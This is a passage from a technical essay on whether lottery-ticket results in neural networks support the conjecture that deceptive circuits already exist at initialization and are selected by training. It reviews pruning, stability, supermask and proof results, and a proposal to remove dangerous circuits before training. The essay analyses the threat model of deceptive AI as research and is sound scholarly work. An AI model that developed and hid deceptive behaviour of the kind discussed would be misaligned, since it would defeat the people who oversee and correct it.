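Filan then worked out that the misunderstanding came from Kokotajlo combining the properties of two kinds of ticket. The tickets in the original experiment come from winding back a trained network, but they perform badly before training, and their only advantage is that they are easy to train. The tickets in the later papers perform well before training, but researchers had not found them that way. Kokotajlo replied that this "changes everything (about what I had been thinking)". He added a note to his post saying that Filan had convinced him his understanding was "importantly wrong", or at least went well beyond the evidence. Filan warned that he was relying on abstracts and a skim of one paper.

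So the argument from location fails, but the conjecture could still be true. Filan gave a reason to expect the ticket's weights to develop differently inside the full network, but didn't measure whether they do.

### Two copies from one starting point

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured how much a network's starting weights determine the outcome of training. They trained a network for $k$ steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end on the same images. The copies' training differed only in the random order of the images and, in many cases, in random alterations to them.

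This gives two sets of final weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$. Frankle and colleagues then tested the networks that lie on the straight line between them. Halfway along the line, for example, every weight is the average of its values in the two copies. Writing $E(W)$ for the error of a network with weights $W$, they defined

$$\text{instability}=\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}E\big(\alpha W_1+(1-\alpha)W_2\big)-\frac{E(W_1)+E(W_2)}{2}.$$

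If the error stays flat along the line between the two copies, they ended up in the same valley of the loss landscape, and the order of the images didn't matter much. If the error rises, a ridge separates the copies, and they found different solutions. Frankle and colleagues called a network stable at step $k$ if the rise was below 2 percentage points.

The small MNIST network was stable from step zero. None of the larger networks was. Two copies of the same random network, trained on the same images in a different order, ended up so far apart that the networks between them did no better than guessing. The larger networks all became stable later on, some after only 1.5% to 3% of training, but ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 25 million weights, took 20%. (Copies made later have less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with full-length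 training for every copy. The results were indistinguishable.)

They then ran the same test on pruned subnetworks and compared the results with the subnetworks' accuracy. The last two rows use ImageNet, a dataset with 1.28 million training photographs in a thousand classes. An epoch is one pass through all the training photographs.

| | Accuracy of full network | Pruned, weights reset to step 0 | Same mask, new random weights | Pruned network stable from | Full network stable from |
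|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | step 0 | step 0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | epoch 5 | epoch 18 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 78.1% | 75.7% | 75.5% | epoch 6 | epoch 28 |

Using the original initial values raises the subnetwork's accuracy on MNIST by 0.7 percentage points, and the subnetwork practically matches the full network, as it did in 2018. On ImageNet the gain is only 0.2 or 0.3 points, and the subnetwork falls 2.4 points short of the full network, doing about as well as one chosen with a random mask.

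The ImageNet subnetworks do reach full accuracy if their weights are reset to their values from around epoch 5 or 6 instead of step zero. They also become stable at this point, and stability and full accuracy emerged at roughly the same reset point in the other large networks too. Frankle and colleagues stopped calling these subnetworks "winning tickets" and call them "matching" subnetworks instead, because their weights are no longer random.

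This counts against the idea that the circuits are there at step zero. Whatever makes the surviving weights a good starting point for the ImageNet subnetwork is mostly missing from their random values and present five epochs later, after the full network has trained on every photograph five times. The simplest reading is that this training put it there. The ImageNet result is evidence about the network with weights $\theta_k$, after many updates, and provides very little evidence about $\theta_0$, which the base case of Demski's induction concerns.

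Someone who favours selection can reply that instability is expected if a random network contains many tickets and the order of the images decides which one wins. This fits the data, but it means that the random weights alone don't determine the winner, and a good ticket found at the end of one run may have played no special role in the next. The weaker claim that much of the outcome is fixed early, long before the network is good at its task, still holds. That probably matters to anyone who wants to shape a network's eventual behaviour, though it leaves a period after the first update in which to act.

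Recent papers still support the need for early-training weights. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) introduces a method, Concrete Ticket Search, that aims to avoid the heavy computation of iterative pruning. On deeper models, iterative pruning still finds no tickets unless the weights are reset to their values from slightly after initialization. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) makes the same point for large networks.

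### Other tickets in the same random network

Iterative magnitude pruning is only one search method, so its failure to find a ticket at step zero doesn't prove that none exists. In *Finding Stable Subnetworks at Initialization with Dataset Distillation*, McDermott and Parhi (2025) found some tickets that it misses. Dataset distillation compresses a training set into a few synthetic images per class, designed so that training on them gives a similar result to training on the full set. They ran the usual prune-and-reset loop on these synthetic images, then trained the resulting subnetwork on real ones.

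The subnetworks pruned on synthetic images were stable from step zero for a small convolutional network on CIFAR10 and a ResNet-10 on ten classes of ImageNet, although the full networks were not. Subnetworks pruned on real images were unstable in the same cases. McDermott and Parhi also pruned first with synthetic images and then with real ones, which gave winning tickets with a tenth as many weights as before on subsets of ImageNet. So the 2019 results understate what random networks contain, at least at this scale.

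This is good news for the hypothesis, but it does little for the conjecture.

McDermott and Parhi compared the two kinds of mask for the same initial weights and found them nearly independent. One random network can therefore contain two largely unrelated subnetworks that both train well, as Filan had suspected. The existence of either does not show which of them, if any, gradient descent strengthens in the full network.

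### When the initial weights make no difference

In 2018, Frankle and Carbin had to change the learning rate to find winning tickets in deeper networks. Frankle and colleagues found that these changes also make the pruned subnetworks stable from the start of training. But a low learning rate also makes the full network worse, and so easier for a subnetwork to match.

In *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, Ma, Yuan and colleagues tested whether the benefit of keeping the original initial weights depends on the learning rate. They trained ResNet-20, a small network with about 270,000 weights, on CIFAR10 and pruned 91.4% of the weights. At a learning rate of 0.005, the full network reached 89.6% accuracy, the ticket 87.4%, and the same mask with fresh random weights 82.9%, so the original values clearly helped. At the more usual rate of 0.1, the full network reached 92.4% and the ticket only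 87.3%, roughly the same as the mask with fresh weights.

Their explanation comes from the full network's own training run, which makes it more relevant to selection than most pruning results. They took the largest tenth of the surviving weights before training and checked how many were still in the largest tenth afterwards. By chance alone, one would expect a tenth of them. At low learning rates the overlap was higher than that, so weights that started large tended to end large. Where the overlap fell to chance, it made no difference whether the subnetwork started from its original values or from new ones. Training had erased the initial ranking. (A weight's size is only a rough guide to its role, so some other trace of the initialization could have survived.)

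Ma and colleagues also proposed a stricter definition of a winning ticket. The ticket must match the full network trained at its best learning rate, and clearly beat both the same mask with fresh weights and an ordinary small network with the same number of weights. They found no clear example in the networks they tried, though one came close. They still expected such tickets to exist in networks of a suitable size.

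Newer results are mixed. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same controls to Bayesian networks, which learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The winning tickets performed best in every configuration. But for two of the architectures, ResNet18 and VGG11, using fresh weights or shuffling the mask within each layer gave comparable accuracy. In those networks, most of the benefit seems to come from knowing how many connections to keep in each layer.

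A selection account could still be right despite these results if the initial weights matter in a way the controls don't detect. But the best evidence that particular initial values matter comes from small networks and low learning rates, while the argument about deceptive circuits is meant to apply to large networks that developers train as well as they can.

### Tickets that relearn an old solution

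Where the original values do help, the reason may have more to do with the end of training than with the beginning. In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) compared trained tickets with the pruned network that supplied their masks, which they call the pruning solution. They did this for a small MNIST network with 95% of its weights removed and a ResNet-50 with 80% removed. The ResNet-50 tickets started from the weights at step 2,000, because the weights at step zero don't work.

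The MNIST tickets started at an average distance of 13.6 from the pruning solution, compared with 17.5 for random weights, and finished more than three times as close. The ResNet-50 tickets finished more than five times as close. Evci and colleagues also measured error along straight lines between networks, as in the stability experiments. They found no ridge of higher error between the trained tickets and the pruning solution, but found one between the pruning solution and networks trained from random weights with the same mask.

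The trained tickets also made predictions similar to those of the pruning solution. On ImageNet, their predictions differed from its predictions on 9.4% of the test images, compared with 20.3% for the networks that started from random weights. On MNIST, the figures were 0.9% and 2.8%. Evci and colleagues concluded that tickets succeed by relearning the pruning solution they came from.

At first sight this supports Kokotajlo, who thought that the ticket was the same at the start and end of training. The starting weights do lead back to the same place even with the rest of the network removed, which is some evidence against Filan's expectation that the ticket's weights would develop quite differently alone.

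However, the mask comes from the solution, and in the ResNet-50 experiment the starting weights also contain 2,000 steps of training. The result therefore doesn't show that the solution existed before training. It fits selection, but it equally fits construction, in which training builds a solution and the mask and early weights preserve enough of it for a second run to build it again.

Relearning also doesn't happen everywhere. Bebchuk and Shavit studied toy networks that learn logical formulas, in which each clause is represented by readable patterns of positive and negative weights, called codes. In their main example, the full network reached an accuracy of 0.978. Its ticket, which kept a quarter of the weights in one layer, reached 0.963 when trained alone, but could do so with completely different codes. During training, a code sometimes moved from an overloaded neuron to one with more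 room. In these toy networks, then, the initial weights narrow down what training builds but don't determine where in the network it is built.

Knowing that training returns to the same valley in the loss landscape is not enough to predict whether the resulting network will be deceptive. Even the ResNet-50 tickets that relearned the same solution disagreed with one another on about 9% of test images, although they had the same mask and starting weights. A deceptive network would differ from an honest one only on rare inputs, so both could be in the same valley.

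### Filan's proposed test

Filan told Kokotajlo that he would change his mind if winding back a trained and pruned network produced a subnetwork that already performed well without further training. He would find that "pretty convincing", because it would be too much of a coincidence if the subnetworks at the start and the end were unrelated. He would still want to check whether their weights were the same.

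That check is difficult because different weights can compute the same function. In a network whose neurons replace negative sums with zero, doubling all the weights going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. In the toy network, doing this to neuron A changes its input weights from 0.9 and −0.2 to 1.8 and −0.4, and its output weight from 0.5 to 0.25. The rescaling can also change the mask. Removing the two smallest weights from the original version leaves neuron A connected to the output. In the rescaled version, that connection is one of the two smallest, so pruning removes it and neuron A no longer affects the output.

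*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* turns Filan's suggestion into a comparison of two ways to find a ticket in the same random network. The first would train the network, prune it and rewind the weights, and the second would search for a good mask while the weights stay frozen. If the two methods produced almost identical subnetworks, that would be very strong evidence for the conjecture.

*Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this test, though it was meant to improve methods for finding masks, not to settle the conjecture. The experiment used a network with three hidden layers and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Every method started from the same random weights and produced a mask. Christopherson and colleagues then restored the random weights and measured accuracy without further training.

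| How the mask was found | Accuracy before training the subnetwork | Accuracy after training it |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.9% | 83.0% |
| Iterative magnitude pruning | 64.2% | 83.6% |
| Mask search with frozen weights (edge-popup) | 77.7% | 82.9% |

All three masks keep 10% of the weights. The full network, once trained, reached 84.5%.

The middle row comes close to what Filan asked for. Winding back a trained network gave a subnetwork that was right about two thirds of the time before any further training, compared with a tenth of the time for guessing. Results were similar for a convolutional network on CIFAR10, with accuracies of 41.7% for iterative pruning, 46.2% for edge-popup and 9.2% for a random mask. Bebchuk and Shavit's toy ticket also did well before retraining, with an accuracy of 0.856. So Filan's two kinds of ticket are not as separate as they seemed in his exchange with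 Kokotajlo.

But the result falls short of his condition in two ways. An accuracy of 64.2% is well below the trained network's 84.5%, whereas the untrained tickets he had in mind were supposed to match a trained network. And the main experiments compare the masks' accuracy, not their connections, so two masks could both do well yet share few connections.

The last column gives a further reason for caution, because even the random mask came within 1.5 points of the full network after training. In this experiment almost any subnetwork of that size can learn the task, so being trainable hardly distinguishes one from another. Iterative pruning adds accuracy before training, which comes from a mask chosen with the help of a trained network.

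Nobody seems to have published the direct comparison of masks. It would take little compute on networks of this size, but the result would need careful interpretation. Two unrelated masks that each keep 10% of the weights would share about a tenth of their connections by chance. The overlap would probably be somewhat higher even if training did not select a ticket, because both methods follow gradients computed from the same images. Near-total overlap would be hard to explain unless training had kept a subnetwork that was useful from the start. Low overlap would be weaker evidence against selection, since a random network may contain many good tickets and the two methods could have found different ones.

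## Whether a subnetwork that works untrained is already a circuit

The best evidence that circuits exist before training comes from the second of Filan's two kinds of ticket, subnetworks that perform well while their weights are still random. If someone deletes connections from a random network and what remains can recognize dogs, it is natural to say that the dog recognizer was already there. Kokotajlo relied on papers that report such subnetworks. So did a reader who doubted Wentworth's claim that random networks contain no dog recognizers. The reader cited an untrained subnetwork that gets 65% on CIFAR10, where one of the ten classes is dogs.

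### Masks for networks that nobody has trained

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) trained small networks, used the trained weights only to choose a mask, and tested the mask on the original random weights. With Frankle and Carbin's rule, which keeps the weights that end up largest, an untrained network classified nearly 40% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Keeping only weights that ended up large and still had their original sign gave about 80% on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR10. They called masks that make an untrained network beat guessing supermasks.

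People usually quote higher figures, 86% and 41%, but these come from a variant that replaces each surviving weight with a constant of the same sign, so the network keeps only the signs of its initial weights.

The same-sign rule seems to work because it makes the masked random network a crude copy of the trained one. It keeps a weight at its initial value if training left that weight large and with the same sign, and sets it to zero otherwise. The masked network's ability to classify digits therefore comes from the training run.

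Zhou and colleagues next froze the random weights and trained the mask directly. They gave each connection a probability of being kept and adjusted those probabilities with SGD. In some runs they also scaled up each layer's surviving weights to make up for the missing ones.

| | Mask from a trained network | Same, weights replaced by constants | Learned mask | Learned mask, rescaled weights | Ordinary training |
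|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, MNIST | 79.3% | 86.3% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Four convolutional layers, CIFAR10 | 23.7% | 39.7% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| Six convolutional layers, CIFAR10 | 24.0% | 41.0% | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

On MNIST, then, choosing which random weights to delete works about as well as adjusting them.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) scaled this up to ImageNet in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, using edge-popup, the mask search with frozen weights that Christopherson and colleagues later compared with iterative pruning. Each connection has a score, and the network uses only the connections with the highest scores in each layer. For a connection from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$ with fixed random weight $w_{uv}$, the score changes at each step by

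$$s_{uv}\leftarrow s_{uv}-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\,Z_u\,w_{uv},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $I_v$ is the total input to $v$, $Z_u$ is the output of $u$ and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Ordinary gradient descent would change the weight itself by $-\alpha\,(\partial L/\partial I_v)\,Z_u$. Edge-popup calculates the same quantity, multiplies it by the fixed weight and adds the result to the score. It is gradient descent with the result stored somewhere else.

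A random Wide ResNet-50 has about 69 million weights. Keeping 30% of them, edge-popup found a subnetwork that scored 73.3% on ImageNet, the same as a trained ResNet-34, which has slightly more weights than the subnetwork. The random weights in each layer all had the same size and differed only in sign. With weights drawn from a normal distribution, the subnetwork scored 67.95%. The whole Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1% with ordinary training. The search for the subnetwork was long, since edge-popup ran for 100 epochs, the same number as ordinary training.

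Accuracy was best when the mask kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible masks, which is largest when half the weights are kept. Accuracy also rose when they widened the random network but kept the subnetwork the same size, which also increases the number of possible masks. In both cases, accuracy was higher when the search had more masks to choose from.

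Diffenderfer and Kailkhura (2021), in *Multi-Prize Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, went further and reduced every surviving weight to its sign, with one common scale per layer. They hypothesize that a large enough random network contains several subnetworks that match a trained network's accuracy without training, even with their weights reduced this way. On CIFAR10, a masked ResNet-18 with 2.2 million one-bit weights reached 94.8% accuracy, compared with 93.02% for an ordinary trained ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights. On ImageNet, they report 74.03% for a masked Wide ResNet-50 and 73.27% for a trained ResNet-34. A trained Wide ResNet-50 still scores well above both.

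The one-bit weights matter for the alignment argument because such a subnetwork keeps only a random sign for each weight from initialization. It is hard to see how random signs could already contain a circuit.

### Proofs that the masks exist

The claim that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs well without training is known as the strong lottery ticket hypothesis. Ramanujan and colleagues give an informal argument for it. Let $q$ be the chance that a given subnetwork happens to be close enough to a good network. If there are $S$ subnetworks, the chance that none of them is close enough is roughly $(1-q)^S$. However small $q$ is, a wide enough network has so many subnetworks that this becomes negligible. (The formula treats subnetworks as independent, although they share weights.)

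*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof. It shows how a random network can be pruned to imitate any target network of a given size with suitably bounded weights, one connection at a time. Suppose a connection in the target has weight 0.37. The random network has an extra layer between the two neurons, so a signal can travel from one to the other through any of many intermediate neurons. Each route multiplies the signal by two random weights. With enough routes, one will multiply it by nearly 0.37, and the mask deletes the others. Because the neurons pass on only positive sums, the construction needs one route for positive inputs and another for negative ones. Repeating this for every connection reproduces the whole target, in a random network that is twice as deep as the target and much wider.

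The weak point of Malach and colleagues' result was how much wider the random network had to be than the target. *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* (Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata, 2020) gives the example of a target with ten layers of 100 neurons, an error of at most 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure. In that case, Malach and colleagues' bound requires up to 2 × 10¹⁵ intermediate neurons per target weight, while the new bound requires 630.

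The saving comes from adding routes together. Suppose the target weight is again 0.37, and four routes have random strengths of 0.90, −0.62, 0.11 and 0.25. The best single route is 0.25, which is off by 0.12. If the mask keeps the last two routes, their strengths add up to 0.36, which is off by only 0.01.

A set of four numbers has 16 subsets, and a set of twenty has about a million. To get within $\varepsilon$ of a target using a single random number, you need about $1/\varepsilon$ numbers to choose from. If you can add numbers together, a constant multiple of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is enough, as George Lueker proved in 1998. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles how many numbers you need when picking one, but adds only a fixed number when summing subsets.

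Orseau and colleagues could prove their version only for weights drawn from a special distribution with many values near zero. In *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020) used Lueker's theorem to cover more ordinary distributions, including the bell curve. For a target with $d$ neurons per layer and $l$ layers, they compare the required widths as follows, leaving out constants and minor factors.

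| | Width of the random network |
|---|---|
| Malach and colleagues | $d^5l^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Orseau and colleagues | $d^2\log(dl)$ |
| Pensia and colleagues | $d\log(dl/\varepsilon)$ |

They also tested this on a trained MNIST network with 397,000 weights, rebuilding each weight from a handful of random numbers, about 3.7 million in total. The rebuilt network kept its accuracy of 97.19%. Finding the right subsets of random numbers took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

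The order of the words in their theorem is important. Write $\mathcal{F}$ for the set of all target networks of the given size, and $g_m$ for the random network $g$ with mask $m$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random weights,

$$\text{for every } f\in\mathcal{F}\text{ there is a mask } m \text{ with } \sup_{\lVert x\rVert\le 1}\lVert f(x)-g_m(x)\rVert<\varepsilon.$$

The random weights are drawn before the target is chosen, so a single random network is enough for all targets. The error bound also holds for every input in the allowed range, however rare. If the target reads road signs correctly except when they have a yellow sticker, some subnetwork does the same, to within $\varepsilon$.

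If a network "contains" whatever some mask would produce from it, a wide random network almost certainly contains an approximation of every deceptive network up to a certain size. In this sense, mathematicians have proved one step in Demski's argument, that the malign ticket is already there, but they have proved the same for every honest or useless network of that size.

These proofs concern networks in which each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Later papers prove the strong hypothesis for convolutional networks, and *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) addresses attention, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of a text. Attention matters here because alignment researchers worry mostly about transformers, the design behind today's language models. But a theorem of this type would still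 only show what a mask can produce, and the dispute is over whether that counts as a circuit.

### How much information a mask carries

A mask over $N$ weights can carry up to $N$ bits of information, one per weight, while picking the best of a million ready-made circuits takes about 20 bits.

The mask that keeps 30% of a Wide ResNet-50's weights is one of about $2^{61{,}000{,}000}$ masks of that size, so it can carry about 61 million bits. The correct labels for all of ImageNet's training photographs would take about 13 million. The 61 million bits are only a capacity, and the search doesn't have to supply all of them, since many different masks presumably work about equally well. If a fraction $q$ of masks work, the search has to supply about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. But Ramanujan and colleagues' existence argument requires $S$ to exceed $1/q$, which means $N$ must exceed $\log_2(1/q)$, so the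 argument guarantees a good subnetwork just when the mask has enough bits to specify one.

Pensia and colleagues use the same kind of counting to prove that nobody can do much better than their logarithmic width. Suppose the target is a single layer with $d^2$ weights, each specified to precision $\varepsilon$. There are then roughly $(1/\varepsilon)^{d^2}$ distinguishable targets, and $2^N$ masks have to cover them all, so

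$$N\ \gtrsim\ d^2\log_2(1/\varepsilon).$$

No distribution of initial weights lets a random network cover all those targets with a mask shorter than a description of the target.

In fact, the mask may well be longer than a direct record of the trained weights, which wouldn't need the random network at all. If the weights of the rebuilt MNIST network lie between −1 and 1, recording each one to within 0.01 takes fewer than 7 bits, or about 2.6 million bits for all 397,000. The mask that rebuilds them has 3.7 million entries.

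This is the point of the thought experiment with parallel connections of weight 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The proofs work in almost the same way, although nobody initializes a network with those weights. Orseau and colleagues break each target weight into pieces of decreasing size, like the digits of a binary number, and sample random weights until they have one of roughly each size. (They use powers of 3/2 instead of 2, because random pieces are never exactly the right size.) The mask then selects which of these random weights to add up.

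Deleting connections isn't essential either. *Slot Machines* (2021) describes a method that keeps every connection and selects each weight from a short list of fixed random values. With two values per connection, LeNet-300-100 reached 97.0% on MNIST, and with eight it reached 98.2%. Selecting between two values is a yes-or-no decision for each connection, as it is with a mask, and works about as well. Few people would say the selected combination of values was a circuit beforehand.

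Searching for a mask has the usual difficulties of learning, and Orseau and colleagues write that "Pruning is as hard as learning." Zhou and colleagues had to stop their search early for the four- and six-layer networks because the learned masks overfitted the training images. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can be guaranteed to find the best mask for every kind of data, because such a method would also solve learning problems that are known to be intractable in general. Ordinary training has no such guarantee either, but both it and edge-popup still work.

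Zhou and colleagues had reached a similar view by experiment, and summed it up as "masking is training". When they froze pruned weights at their initial values instead of setting them to zero, the networks usually did worse. They then set a pruned weight to zero only if training had moved it toward zero, and froze it at its initial value otherwise. This did as well as ordinary pruning when they removed few weights, and better when they removed many. The opposite rule did worse than choosing between the two at random. Setting a weight to zero therefore seems to help when training was already moving it toward zero, and a mask chosen this way is a large step in the direction training was taking.

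If masking is a kind of training, someone who favours selection could reply that training is perhaps largely a kind of masking. Orseau and colleagues suggest that an important part of what SGD does may be to drive the weights of unneeded connections to zero and so reveal the winning tickets. The lottery ticket conjecture would then be close to true. Training can't consist only of removing connections, because the weights in Frankle and Carbin's tickets grew during training, but fading connections could still be a large part of it. Even then, a neuron would come to respond to dogs only as its other inputs faded, which is closer to construction than the word "reveal" suggests.

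### Whether any neuron responds to dogs

Wentworth objected that the neurons of a hidden dog recognizer don't respond to dogs until a mask cuts them off from the rest of the network, so gradient descent has nothing to strengthen. The subnetwork may well deserve to be called a circuit once the mask is applied, but the same neurons compute something else without it.

A rough estimate suggests how much a neuron's input differs between the full network and the subnetwork. Suppose a mask keeps a random 30% of the connections into each neuron, and all the inputs vary independently and by similar amounts. The kept connections then account for 30% of the variation in a first-layer neuron's total input, so the correlation between its total in the full network and in the subnetwork is about $\sqrt{0.3}\approx0.55$. Neurons in the next layer get inputs that already differ, so each layer multiplies the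 correlation by a similar factor, and it falls to about 0.16 after three layers and 0.002 after ten. A mask found by search isn't random, and many modern networks have shortcuts between layers that would slow the decline. Still, Wentworth's objection looks weak for edge detectors near the input and strong for anything as elaborate as a dog recognizer.

Demski proposed the looser standard of a weighted sum of neurons that tracks dogs, and Wentworth more or less accepted it. This leaves open what a weighted sum of random neurons can do.

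Malach and colleagues proved a relevant result for a different purpose. They compare two ways to prune a network with one hidden layer. The first deletes individual connections, which changes what the hidden neurons compute. The second deletes whole neurons, so each surviving neuron computes what it did before. They prove that deleting neurons is, up to a reasonable increase in size, exactly as powerful as leaving the hidden neurons random and training only the weights from them to the output, which is Demski's weighted sum.

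Demski's standard is reasonable, but meeting it with random neurons is harder than it sounds. Malach and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for normally distributed inputs, a weighted sum of random neurons can't imitate a single neuron with arbitrary weights unless the number of random neurons or the size of the output weights grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Deleting individual connections can imitate that neuron with a network of moderate size. In this setting, then, the power of the strong lottery ticket hypothesis comes almost entirely from changing what the neurons compute, rather than from selecting neurons that are already useful. The proof covers only one hidden layer and unstructured inputs, and random neurons may do better on structured inputs such as photographs.

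Another reader thought Wentworth was exaggerating how wrong the lottery picture is. The reader argued that each connection in a random network belongs to a great many subcircuits, some good and some bad, and that its gradient measures how much it contributes to the good ones relative to the bad ones. On this view, a hidden circuit only has to affect the sum, even if it has no neuron that responds to dogs.

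This is partly right, as the toy network from the table of masks shows. With both inputs at 1, neuron A has the value 0.7, and the gradient for the connection from A to the output is proportional to that value. The value is the sum of 0.9 from input 1, through a connection the mask keeps, and −0.2 from input 2, through a connection the mask deletes. So part of the gradient comes from the ticket. In general, as long as the same neurons stay active, the gradient for a weight is a sum over all the paths from input to output that pass through it, including those entirely within the ticket.

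So Wentworth overstates his case if he means that the ticket has no influence on the gradient. But the ticket accounts for most of the sum in the toy network because there are only two paths. In a large network, almost all the paths through a given connection leave the ticket somewhere. If a mask keeps 30% of the connections in each of ten layers, only about one path in 170,000 stays inside the ticket. The contributions from the other paths may partly cancel, but the ticket's share still need not determine which way the weight moves. The same connection also belongs to a huge number of other subnetworks that would perform equally well, and nothing in the gradient distinguishes the ticket from them.

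The same reader added that gradient descent needs random initial weights, because otherwise the gradients are the same everywhere. In the network with parallel connections, if every pair of neurons in adjacent layers has the same set of connections, all the neurons in a layer compute the same thing and receive the same updates, so they remain identical however long training lasts. Pruning could then produce any circuit of the network's size, but gradient descent could produce very few of them.

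Real random networks are not like that, and they do train, but the critic who compared them to a rock was right that the content comes from outside. Getting an agent out of a rock would require an interpretation that supplied all of the agent's content. In a random network, the mask plays that role, and it would have to come from a search that rewarded deception.

### Removing dangerous circuits before training

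In *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, summarizes discussions among researchers who study how neural networks work internally. Under the heading of lottery tickets, Conjecture notes that dangerous circuits might exist in networks at initialization, and asks whether they could be removed safely, for example without ever running the network.

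Robert Kirk, a PhD student in machine learning at University College London, replied that this was "a bit of a non-sequitur". He guessed the connection was that lottery tickets somehow involve removing circuits at the start of training, but he pointed out that researchers know which ones to remove only after training has finished. He still thought the hypothesis could be useful in other ways. Winning tickets might be easier to interpret because they have fewer connections, and understanding why they exist might help predict which circuits are likely to emerge.

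The later mask searches partly avoid Kirk's objection, because edge-popup finds a subnetwork without training any weights. But it still needs data and must run the network many thousands of times. To find a deceptive subnetwork with edge-popup, developers would need examples that reward deceptive behaviour, which amounts to Demski's malign training run with a mask instead of weights. The search would find one of an enormous number of masks that produce similar behaviour.

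Deleting the connections in that mask wouldn't help much either. Suppose a dangerous circuit requires a connection of 0.37 and a harmless one requires −0.37, and the four random strengths are the same as before, 0.90, −0.62, 0.11 and 0.25. Keeping 0.11 and 0.25 gives 0.36, close enough for the dangerous circuit, and keeping −0.62 and 0.25 gives exactly −0.37 for the harmless one. Deleting 0.25 removes both masks, but the other three strengths add up to 0.39, so the dangerous circuit is still available. The closest remaining sum to −0.37 is −0.51, so the deletion does more damage to the harmless circuit than to the dangerous one.

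## The version in which training picks from the tangent space

Wentworth gave up on subnetworks but kept the idea that the random weights determine a set of candidates before training begins. In his version, each candidate is a list of changes to the weights across the whole network, and training doesn't delete anything.

### Tickets without pruning

Suppose training changes the initial weights $\theta_0$ by $\Delta\theta$, so that the final output is $f(x;\theta_0+\Delta\theta)$. If the changes are small, one can approximate this by taking the initial output and adding each weight's change multiplied by the sensitivity of the output to that weight:

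$$F(x)=f(x;\theta_0)+\sum_i \Delta\theta_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_i}(x;\theta_0).$$

This is the same step that replaces a curve with its tangent line. The sensitivities are derivatives at the initial weights, so they are fixed once the program has drawn $\theta_0$. Only $\Delta\theta$ can vary, and each choice of $\Delta\theta$ gives one definite function of the input. Wentworth counts each of these functions as a ticket, and together they make up the parameter tangent space. (The approximation is linear only in the weights. As a function of an image, $F$ can be very complicated.)

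The smallest useful example has two weights, $f(x;\theta)=\theta_1\theta_2x$, starting at (1, 0.5). The network initially computes $0.5x$. Its derivatives are $\theta_2x=0.5x$ and $\theta_1x=x$, so

$$F(x)=(0.5+0.5\,\Delta\theta_1+\Delta\theta_2)\,x.$$

Suppose the right answer is $0.6x$. In the linear approximation, any pair of changes with $0.5\,\Delta\theta_1+\Delta\theta_2=0.1$ produces it, and there are infinitely many such pairs. The smallest, measured by the sum of squares, is (0.04, 0.08). In the real network, this pair gives a coefficient of 1.04 × 0.58 ≈ 0.603, so the approximation is nearly exact. The pair (2, −0.9) also solves the equation, but the real network's output is then $-1.2x$.

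If the right answer is $2x$, even the smallest solution, (0.6, 1.2), fails, because the real network then outputs $(1.6 \times 1.7)x = 2.72x$. The error is always $\Delta\theta_1\Delta\theta_2x$, the term that the linear formula leaves out.

In this example, all the solutions for a given target are the same function, because the network can only multiply $x$ by a number. In larger networks, tickets that produce the same outputs on the training data can produce different outputs on other inputs. The six-weight network from the table of masks outputs 0.17 when both inputs are 1. One ticket raises this output to 0.2 by adding 0.06 to the weight from input 1 to neuron A, and another does so by adding 0.06 to the weight from input 2 to neuron A. When input 1 is 1 and input 2 is 0, the first ticket outputs 0.48 and the second 0.45. Training on the original example alone gives no basis for choosing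 between them.

Wentworth believed that this picture closely describes large networks, and compared all of training to one step of Newton's method, which solves an equation by following the tangent line to where it crosses zero.

### Why some networks stay near their tangent space

The theory behind this belief concerns how learning from one example affects the output on another. Suppose the network outputs $f(x')$ on a training example whose right answer is $y'$. With a squared loss and a small learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent changes the output on some other input $x$ by about

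$$\eta\,\big(y'-f(x')\big)\,K(x,x'),\qquad K(x,x')=\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_i}(x)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_i}(x').$$

$K$ is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the same weights matter for both inputs, so that correcting the answer to one also shifts the answer to the other. If the derivatives keep their initial values, $K$ never changes, and one can calculate the entire course of training from $K$, the initial output and the data. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that nothing that happens inside the network during training then affects what it learns.

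In the two-weight example, $K(x,x')=(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)\,xx'$, which starts at $1.25\,xx'$. Training towards $0.6x$ in very small steps raises the coefficient from 1.25 to about 1.42, while training towards $2x$ raises it to about 4.07. In the second case, the tangent space at the start is a poor guide to the end of training.

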